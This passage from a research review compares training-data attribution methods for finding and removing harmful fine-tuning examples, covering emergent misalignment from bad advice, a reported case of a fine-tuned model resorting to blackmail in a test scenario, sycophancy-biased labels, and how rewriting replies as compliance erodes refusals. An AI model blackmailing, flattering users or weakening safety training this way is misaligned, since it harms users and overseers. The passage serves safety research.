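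The refusals hardly affected the best safety classifiers. WildGuard went from 0.83 to 0.82, and Llama Guard 3 from 0.78 to 0.77.

On JailbreakBench without refusals, the gradient-based methods scored at least 0.999 on both 1-billion-parameter models, slightly above WildGuard's 0.989. With 100 refusals added to the 70 unsafe examples, the gradient-based methods scored between 0.37 and 0.60. EK-FAC scored 0.37 on both models, close to the score of about 0.41 that a method would get by ranking all 170 of these examples at the top in random order. EK-FAC could apparently tell both kinds of example from ordinary chat, but not a harmful reply from a refusal. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the similar style of the examples.

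A filter that flags refusals along with harmful replies removes some of the training data meant to make the model safe. A target that contrasts a refusal with a compliant reply might separate the two, but none of the methods in the benchmark used one.

On the Llama 1B model, correcting for curvature with EK-FAC worked slightly better than the plain dot product in both settings, but took 12 GPU-hours instead of 1.25. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product made more difference, which is consistent with the suspicion that gradients with large norms distorted the rankings in the 2024 test. LESS and this benchmark's representation similarity method also use cosine similarity.

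WildGuard's lead needs some qualification. It scored 0.93 on XSTest-Response, but its developers also created that dataset, so the dataset may suit it. On ToxicChat, WildGuard scored only 0.56, while representation similarity on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.99 before the refusals were added and 0.60 afterwards.

### Replacing target examples with a concept direction

Any small set of target replies will share topics and phrases unrelated to the harm. *Concept Influence*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI and its collaborators in February 2026, replaces the target replies' loss with a direction in the model's activations. The direction can be a persona vector, the average difference in activations between replies that show a trait, such as "evil", and replies that do not.

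Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for a test input x, and let v be the direction. The behaviour to trace is then f = v·a(x), the strength of the trait in the activations, and the influence formula becomes

score(z) = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This still requires a gradient and a curvature correction, for which the team used EK-FAC. They also derived two approximations that need neither:

1. By the chain rule, each gradient with respect to the weights is a gradient with respect to the activations, multiplied by a matrix that relates activations to weights. Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, and then doing the same with the product of the two relating matrices, leaves −v·∇ₐL(z). This measures whether reducing the loss on z would push the activations along v.
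2. Replacing the remaining gradient with a difference between activations gives v·[a(p, y) − a(p, y′)], where p is the training prompt, y is its training reply and y′ is the reply the model would have given. This score is the projection difference.
3. Leaving out the model's own reply gives v·a(p, y), the score that a vector filter uses.

The two approximations can rank examples differently. Suppose a villain's speech in a story has a projection of 0.60 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own version of the speech would have 0.55. A piece of bad medical advice has a projection of 0.30, and the model's own advice would have 0.05. The vector filter ranks the speech first because its projection is higher. The projection difference is 0.05 for the speech and 0.25 for the advice, so ranking by difference puts the advice first. That order is sensible because the model has more to learn from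 the advice.

These steps are drastic, and the derivation doesn't bound their error. Scores from the vector-based methods generally correlated more with each other than with scores from standard influence functions. The two methods that use gradients correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. A vector filter that works well is therefore better understood as a concept detector than as a close approximation of influence.

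The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets that induce emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school math with mistakes. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the data, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had an LLM judge rate how evil or sycophantic it was.

Concept Influence changed the traits more predictably than standard influence functions did on all four datasets. The projection-based methods also beat standard influence functions when the harm in the training data resembled the trait, as with medical advice and "evil". When the training data was faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is the best evidence here that gradients are worth computing when harm is not visible in the text. However, half the data was harmful,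 so the test provides little evidence about finding rare examples.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, and about 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time needed to compute the curvature.

The more realistic test used the English part of Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

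That is a good result for a filter that needs no gradients, but the whole range is under two points. Some of the improvement may also come from training on less data, which would leave the model closer to its original score. Standard influence functions did slightly better than Concept Influence when a very small share of the data was selected, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did worse when the share exceeded 10%.

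### Why the studies disagree

The rarity of harmful examples explains only part of the disagreement. LiSSA failed when 8% of the data was harmful, yet gradient-based methods found the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly when they made up only 0.7% of the data. Jiao and colleagues suggest that JailbreakBench was easy because its examples have a very regular structure. On ToxicChat, which is more varied, LESS scored 0.29 to 0.50 with the same 10,000 chats. The number of benign examples therefore matters less than how many of them resemble the harmful ones.

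The methods also differ in how many targets they use. Li and colleagues scored the data separately for each test prompt, so any accidental feature of that prompt could affect the ranking. Jiao and colleagues averaged over 10 to 30 targets, and a concept direction is averaged over many replies before scoring. Averaging reduces the effect of accidental features, except those that all the targets share. For example, if every target is a reply to a harmful request, a refusal of such a request still shares a topic with the targets.

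Whether LESS appears to outperform safety classifiers depends on which classifiers it is compared with. On Pythia-1B, its average AUPRC without refusals was 0.70, well above OpenAI's moderation service (0.27) and ShieldGemma (0.53) but below Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. An advantage of "up to" 7.5% also calls for caution, because it is the largest margin in a set of comparisons and may not be typical.

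### Harmful labels and causal influence

Even a method with a perfect AUPRC may miss the examples that change the model. A harmful example may have no effect because the model already behaves that way, or because a near-duplicate teaches the same thing. Benign examples can also weaken a model's safety training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the model's representations to find such examples in benign datasets. Removing them reduced the loss of safety when models were fine-tuned for programming, mathematics and medical questions. If a test counts only planted harmful examples as correct, flagging these benign ones would lower a method's score.

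When Jiao and colleagues traced facts to training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 results from keyword search included 87% of the examples that stated a given fact, while those from LESS included 4%. Yet removing LESS's top ten examples and retraining the model reduced its accuracy more, leaving it with 29% correct answers, compared with 39% after removing keyword search's top ten. LESS had evidently found examples that supported the facts without being labelled as their source, as the gradient-based methods did in the removal test by Yu and colleagues.

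They also tested filtering unsafe data. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked highest and retrained the models. GPT-4o rated the models' replies to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share that received a 5. The table shows the average rate across Pythia-1B and the two Llama models. GradSafe is a detector that compares gradients with those of known unsafe examples.

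| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, unfiltered | 22.4% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 17.3% | 77.3% | 52.0% |
| 30 removed by representation similarity | 16.9% | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| 30 removed by GradSafe | 17.3% | 68.7% | 54.2% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 12.7% | 61.3% | 48.2% |
| No unsafe examples added | 16.0% | 58.7% | 45.5% |

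WildGuard was better than LESS at recovering the labels, but removing the examples it chose hardly improved the models on two of the three datasets. LESS gave the lowest rate of the four filters in all nine combinations of model and dataset. If the filters were equally good, the chance of any one of them winning all nine would be about 1 in 65,000. These results support using gradients to decide which harmful examples matter most, even when a classifier is better at finding them.

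The individual figures are much less reliable. On JailbreakBench, every filtered version of Pythia-1B had a higher attack success rate than the unfiltered one, although removing unsafe examples should not make a model less safe. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples with LESS appeared to work better than leaving out all 97 unsafe ones. Variation between training runs probably explains both results. The rates are also consistent with only 10 to 30 test prompts per dataset, answered five times each, and answering the same prompt repeatedly does not reduce the variation between training runs.

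Jiao and colleagues didn't test removing 30 random examples, but a random 30 would include fewer than one unsafe example on average, so the unfiltered model is a reasonable substitute for that baseline. A more serious limitation is that they retrained only in the setting without added refusals. If some of the examples LESS removed were refusals, removing them might not make a model safer.

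## What happens when the selected examples are removed, reweighted or rewritten

Deleting the examples that an attribution method selects often changes the model very little. Replacing the replies in those examples, or penalising the model for learning parts of them, can have a much larger effect.

### Removing known bad advice

Rosser and Lee first tried their selection methods on a simple case, the mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete. They then fine-tuned the model again, sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, and had GPT-4o identify the misaligned ones. The methods included EK-FAC, a probe, an LLM judge and an activation method, which compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

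| Examples chosen by | Risky advice removed | Share of all risky advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 97.3% | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC was barely distinguishable from random removal, since the 1.8-point difference is about one standard error with 800 answers per model, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The difference between EK-FAC and the activation method is about four standard errors, so sampling of answers is unlikely to explain it. EK-FAC removed 191 more pieces of risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment.

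As in the filtering tests by Jiao and colleagues, recall alone didn't predict how the retrained model would behave. The risky examples that EK-FAC missed may have been unusually potent, or the benign examples it deleted unusually protective. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each filter has only one reported rate.

Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC was worse than WildGuard at separating bad advice from good, but filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. In an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard scored a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC.

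EK-FAC may have done better in that study because the target contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. Rosser and Lee describe their EK-FAC target only as a set of queries. If their target had no such contrast, the scores may partly have measured how much an example resembled any answer from the model. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the target.

### How few examples can teach a behaviour

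Paulo and colleagues also tested whether influence scores rank harmful examples correctly throughout the range. They sorted their 5,900 examples of bad career advice by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each group. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 points lower for the lowest-scoring group and about 20 points higher for the highest-scoring group. The rate mostly rose from each group to the next, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too.

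Part of this difference arose because the models differed in how well they learned to give bad advice. Training on the lowest-scoring 20% lowered the rate of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores may therefore measure both how efficiently an example teaches the narrow task and how far its effects spread to other questions.

Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. This helps explain why removing the top 20% lowered the misalignment rate by only five points. The remaining 4,720 examples were less influential on average, but they were all harmful, and there were 16 times as many of them as in the random 5%.

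### Removing ordinary fine-tuning data

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee used data with nothing planted in it. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and trained a low-rank adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's official fine-tuning set.

They studied seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
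- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the data with each method, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Another model then scored the retrained model's answers to 100 questions. Removing the top 10% generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusal, and removing 25% still left most of each behaviour in place. The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained without the examples it ranked highest had scores similar to the pre-fine-tuning model's on every other behaviour too, so its training had probably gone wrong.

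Each filter removed 2,500 of the 25,000 examples, yet the model used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often as before. This is especially surprising because only about 50 examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". In another test, Rosser and Lee used the LLM judge's ranking to remove more and more of the data for the both-sides behaviour. The behaviour declined no faster than under random removal.

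Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviours, some less strongly, but did not increase refusals. Rosser and Lee took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusals returned, and were more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing top-ranked examples weakened refusal and adding them restored it, which is strong evidence that they caused it.

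This result is encouraging for safety work, because a curator who knows which examples teach refusal can keep other filters from removing them. But it does little to support gradient-based scores, because the probe and the LLM judge worked best for refusal.

### Why the behaviours survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning teaches the model these behaviours, with nearly every example contributing a little. The second, which they favour, is that the model had already learned them as part of one or more assistant personas, and fine-tuning only made it adopt such a persona more consistently. If so, almost any assistant-style data could bring out all of these behaviours.

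Some evidence supports the second explanation. OLMo's mid-training data included the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set, which was also a source for the later fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening, some of the behaviours became as frequent as in the fine-tuned model, though refusals did not increase. They also repeated the removal test for two behaviours starting from a model without mid-training, and filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

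However, validating feelings is hard to explain this way. In another test, Rosser and Lee gave the mid-trained model the start of a fine-tuned model's answer, cut off just before the behaviour appeared. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model both to validate feelings and to refuse, but filtering removed only refusal. Perhaps the model learned to validate feelings from many examples, or perhaps every method missed the ones that mattered.

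The experiment could also have missed a real effect. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official version. With 100 questions per behaviour, a five-point difference would be hard to detect. Paulo and colleagues used twelve retrainings to measure a difference of that size.

The LLM judge's instructions were probably a poor fit for some of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee used the same prompt for every behaviour, changing only the behaviour's description. They instructed the judge to look for compliance, deference and hedging, and to give most ordinary coding answers a zero. These instructions make sense for bad advice or refusals but much less for bold type, so the judge's failure on bold type is weak evidence that the responsible examples cannot be found.

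The team also deleted the asterisks that mark bold type from the training examples, but the model used bold just as often after retraining. One reader, who attempted a quick replication with help from an AI model, found that deleting the asterisks did reduce bold type when the edit covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different. Neither result is firm enough to settle whether editing works for formatting. In reply to criticism of the post's title, the team agreed that its results do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

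### Why replacing a reply can do more than deleting it

A June 2026 experiment in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* directly compares deleting examples with replacing them. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning set. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used the original replies from OLMo's set, which two other models had written.

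They then looked for small groups of prompts that might be responsible. For date confusion they chose 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail they chose 540 where a reply involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's replies to those prompts with OLMo's removed the behaviour, even though Gemini's replies to all the other prompts stayed in the data. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

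Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, related behaviour elsewhere in the data can still teach the trait. The remaining replies may contain milder versions of it or point to the same persona. The researchers argue that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, because removing those examples removes the behaviour, but not behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data can teach. They chose their groups by guessing, without influence scores. The results for blackmail were also less specific, since almost every replacement affected it.

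The earlier example of two near-duplicates shows why replacement can be so much stronger. Each duplicate pulled θ, the strength of a behaviour, towards 1, and the rest of the training pulled it weakly towards 0. Suppose a curator rewrites one duplicate so that it pulls towards 0 as hard as it used to pull towards 1.

| Change to one duplicate | Strength after retraining | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
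| None | 0.995 | – |
| Deleted | 0.990 | −0.005 |
| Rewritten | 0.498 | −0.498 |

Rewriting has 101 times the effect of deletion, because the rewritten example opposes the remaining duplicate instead of leaving it unopposed.

The influence formula can also estimate the effect of a rewrite. Replacing example z with a new version z′ removes one example and adds another, so the predicted change in the behaviour is

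[score(z′) − score(z)] / n.

Once a model has learned a training example z, the gradient of z is small, and so is its attribution score. A reply that contradicts what the model has learned has a large gradient. In the example with duplicates, the formula predicts the effect of the rewrite exactly because the rewritten version has the same curvature as the original.

### Rewriting the highest- and lowest-scoring examples

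In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same selected examples. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from a version of the Tulu 3 dataset. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Their target set was 300 such questions, each paired with a short reply declining to answer.

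One study scored the data with EK-FAC and selected two groups, each 2.5% of the data: the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it. The study then deleted the group, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced its replies with stock sentences, some declining to answer and others agreeing to help. Every model trained on the examples in the same order, and randomly chosen examples served as a control.

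Deleting or doubling the selected examples comes closest to the change the influence formula describes, but neither reliably moved abstention in the predicted direction. Both generally did no better than the same change to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Other weights and group sizes produced no consistent pattern either. This may be partly because reweighting 2.5% of the data has too small an effect to stand out from training noise. The predictions were therefore of little practical use here, though some of the scores may still have been right.

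Rewriting worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the replies in its selected examples were rewritten as abstentions.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
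| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replies that agreed to help had the opposite effect, and rewriting more examples generally gave a larger change. Along with these gains, all four models declined more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

The same stock replies had a larger effect when given to selected examples than to random ones, which shows that the ranking contains useful information. But rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking. On OLMo 2 1B, Luo and colleagues also chose examples by the absolute size of their scores, which ignores whether an example is predicted to encourage or discourage abstention. When the new replies declined to answer, this worked about as well as using the signed scores. The scores seem to have identified examples relevant to abstention without reliably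 showing whether their original replies encouraged or discouraged it.

When the selected examples were rewritten to decline to answer, EK-FAC did better than simpler selectors, including TRAK, plain gradient dot products and a probe. Many of the examples the probe found already had replies that declined, so rewriting them added little. In Rosser and Lee's filtering tests, by contrast, the probe did better. A curator who wants to delete a behaviour needs examples that already show it, whereas the best examples to rewrite may be prompts that call for the behaviour but whose replies lack it.

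The rankings also carried over between models. OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues then used the 1B model's ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models. This was still generally much more effective than rewriting random examples, although the size of the effect varied. A curator might therefore be able to use a small model's scores to choose which examples to rewrite for a larger one.

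### Rewriting for safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusals on OLMo 2 7B. Their target set was 300 harmful prompts with refusals. The table shows three of their safety tests. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain harmful requests, while XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
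|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Replies rewritten as refusals | Highest-scoring | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Replies rewritten as refusals | Lowest-scoring | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Replies rewritten as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Replies rewritten as compliance | Highest-scoring | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Replies rewritten as compliance | Lowest-scoring | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
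| Replies rewritten as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Weight doubled | Highest-scoring | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Lowest-scoring | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | Highest-scoring | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Lowest-scoring | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Deleting the examples predicted to encourage refusal most gave the same scores on both sets of harmful requests as deleting those predicted to discourage it most. Doubling the weight of the first group slightly lowered both scores. Using attribution to decide which data to delete or reweight would therefore not have helped a curator here.

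Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.795. Rewriting the selected examples also worked better than rewriting random ones on all four other tests that used harmful prompts or jailbreaks, though the margin on HarmBench was small.

The improvement came with far more unnecessary refusals. The XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.504. Luo and colleagues blame the broad target set, which mixed many kinds of harm. The stock replies probably contributed too. A high attribution score does not mean a prompt is harmful, so some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may have received a refusal. A person or a judge could check each prompt and write a suitable reply, but this experiment did not test that.

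Rewriting a small part of the data so that the replies comply with the requests can easily damage safety. Rewriting 1,600 random examples this way lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346, about as low as rewriting the highest-scoring examples did. On HarmBench, rewriting the highest-scoring examples did considerably more damage than rewriting random ones. These figures come from an early stage of fine-tuning, while the model's overall safety score was still rising, so the effects could differ at the end of a full run.

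Goodfire similarly found that swapping the labels of selected preference pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did.

### Penalising toxic tokens

The strongest positive result for influence functions also goes beyond deletion. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) set out to make language models produce less toxic text, such as insults and threats. They first tried the standard procedure, deletion, on a model with 160 million parameters trained on a billion tokens of web text. They scored every document with EK-FAC against a set of toxic passages, removed the highest-scoring documents, and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

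They then made three changes:

1. They subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic passages from that of toxic ones, so that the target no longer included features common to all text.
2. They scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. They kept tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents that had the most of them, and added one neighbour on each side. They stopped when the selection reached 2% of all the tokens.
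3. They left the selected tokens in the data but trained the model to give them a low probability.

If T is the set of selected tokens in a document and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, the new loss is

−Σ log pⱼ (over j not in T) + λ Σ log pⱼ (over j in T).

The first sum is the usual training loss. The second rises when the model gives a selected token a higher probability, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Coalson and colleagues used λ = 1.

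In the tests, the models generated 25 short continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts, and the toxicity measure was the number of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The table gives the results for a one-billion-parameter model. The second classifier specialises in implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping. RAD uses a separate reward model to steer the choice of each token as the model writes.

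| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Same, second classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents a classifier flags | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| RAD | 13.8% | 27.8% | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

Results from the first classifier are somewhat biased towards IF-Guide, because Coalson and colleagues also used that classifier to choose the toxic passages for the target. The improvement was smaller with the second classifier, but IF-Guide was still the best method. It also raised perplexity by 19%. When they applied IF-Guide while training an existing model on more text, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxic continuations became about four to eight times less common.

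Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, which helps separate its effect from that of selecting tokens. The model still reads the selected tokens as context but does not learn to predict them, which is a kind of deletion. On a model with 410 million parameters, this lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 57.5% to 26%, compared with 33.4% for removing the documents that the classifier flagged. Adding the penalty, which trains against the behaviour much as a rewritten reply does, lowered it to 9%. So deletion can work fairly well when it targets the right 2% of tokens, and the poor results with whole documents came partly from treating every token in a document alike.

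The method is sensitive to its settings. With no neighbouring tokens, 43% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation, compared with 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. When λ was greater than 1, training became unstable and the models tended to repeat tokens indefinitely. Coalson and colleagues searched for their settings, and a curator with different data would probably need to search again, which means more retraining.

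It is also uncertain whether the method would work for other safety problems. Text is often toxic because of a few words, so penalising those words removes much of the harm. Bad financial advice can consist entirely of ordinary words that may also appear in good advice. To stop a model from complying with harmful requests, a curator would have to penalise the compliant reply only when it follows such a request. The penalty does depend on context, since each probability is conditional on the preceding text, but the experiments did not measure whether a model can learn that distinction without also refusing harmless requests.

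## Choosing and weighting preference pairs

Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity most when they trained the model against the selected tokens instead of leaving them out. Preference training also pushes the model away from unwanted text, because every pair includes a rejected response. A pair's influence score therefore depends on the difference between its two responses and on how well the model already tells them apart.

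### What one pair contributes

Take a prompt with a chosen response c and a rejected response r. The DPO loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))].

Here π(c) is the probability the model gives to c after the prompt, and π₀(c) is the same probability under a reference model, usually a copy saved before preference training. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards c and away from r, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

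The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the reference probabilities are constants, so the pair's gradient is

g = −β (1 − σ(m)) d, with d = ∇log π(c) − ∇log π(r).

This is a weighted difference between the gradients of the two responses. If the target is a validation set of preference pairs, the minus signs cancel in the influence formula, and

score(z) = β² (1 − σ(m)) d̄ᵀ H⁻¹ d(z),

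where d̄ is the average of (1 − σ(mᵢ)) dᵢ over the validation pairs. A positive score means that the pair should help the model agree with the validation preferences.

What the two responses have in common mostly cancels out in d. So a pair of refusals that differ only in politeness teaches the model little about when to refuse, even though a search for refusals would find that pair.

The weight 1 − σ(m) is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.018 when it is 4. Pairs that the model has learned well therefore score close to zero, as confident tokens do under cross-entropy. Deleting such a pair hardly changes the total gradient, but swapping its labels changes the gradient by βd regardless of the margin. At a margin of 4, swapping has 56 times the effect of deletion.

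### Why the highest scores may not be the best

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the highest-scoring pairs were not the best to train on. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses graded by GPT-4. They scored these pairs against 3,000 validation pairs without using the Hessian. They then split the 5,000 pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third, and tested the results on 300 other pairs.

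Training on the lowest third made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected responses. With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the average margin rose. With the highest third, the margin kept rising, but the test loss fell at first and then rose.

A few pairs with very large margins can cause this mismatch. If two test pairs each have a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.31. If further training moves the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06 because the model now gets one pair badly wrong.

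Zhang and colleagues conclude that the validation set is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so a very high score can mean that a pair fits that set's quirks. Their truncated influence function keeps a pair only if its score is between a lower and an upper cut-off.

They also show mathematically that errors in the validation data make scores less reliable at both ends of the ranking. This does not explain why the middle should be best, because under random noise a higher score still indicates a better pair on average. The scoring method may be part of the cause. Dot products favour pairs with long gradients, and the top third may contain many pairs that all push in the same direction. Heo and colleagues found that such redundancy could make selection by score worse than random selection. If the scoring method is part of the cause, a curvature correction or a penalty for overlap might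 work as well as truncation.

The score also depends on the model, because the model affects both the margin and the gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than across families. They infer that a pair can help one model and harm another. However, differences in selection are only indirect evidence of harm. Luo and colleagues also found that one model's ranking of fine-tuning examples was useful for rewriting another model's data.

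### Cheaper scores and their results

Scoring the 5,000 pairs exactly for the Llama model took about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes that need no gradients.

The loss difference compares the model with a second copy trained on the validation set:

LossDiff(z) = L(z, θ) − L(z, θ_val).

If one small step on the validation loss separates the two sets of weights, the loss difference is proportional to the dot product of the gradients. The other substitute is the margin m, called the implicit reward margin (IRM). The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. Scoring took five minutes, not counting the time to train the second copy of the model.

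On Qwen3-0.6B, the loss difference had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the influence scores. The margin was less dependable. On the Llama model, its linear correlation with the scores fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, perhaps because more pairs had large margins and so scores near zero. The combined rule's selection overlapped with the exact truncated selection by 66% to 78%, but random choice would give a 64% overlap if each selection held 64% of the data.

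The main experiments used 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. The reward-model column shows the results of filtering with a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model that rates responses.

| Model | Share kept | Full data | Random | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
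|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

The gains were 8 to 12 points over the full data and 7 to 12 over random selection. The paper's headline gain of 13.58% is a relative increase averaged over models, benchmarks and training methods. The selected data also gave better results than the full data with SLiC, another preference loss. On the smallest model, the exact truncated scores did about as well as the substitutes, so the substitutes, which take less compute, probably lose little there.

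These results are good evidence that the rule improves general helpfulness as rated by an LLM judge. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs, reported no repeated training runs, and used no safety benchmark.

Selecting data without influence scores can also beat training on the full dataset. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) chose prompts for which the estimated preference varied most between pairs of responses. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave better results than training on all of them. Their method keeps the prompts at one extreme of its ranking, whereas truncation discards both extremes, so truncation's success does not mean that extreme examples are bad under every measure.

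### Reward models and human feedback

Some developers train a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical reward, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with higher rewards. The reward model's loss on a pair is −log σ(R(c) − R(r)), where R is the reward. This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, so influence scores work the same way.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such scores to look for biased human labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and scored the pairs with a compressed version of DataInf. The validation pairs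 favoured concise responses in the first test and less sycophantic ones in the second.

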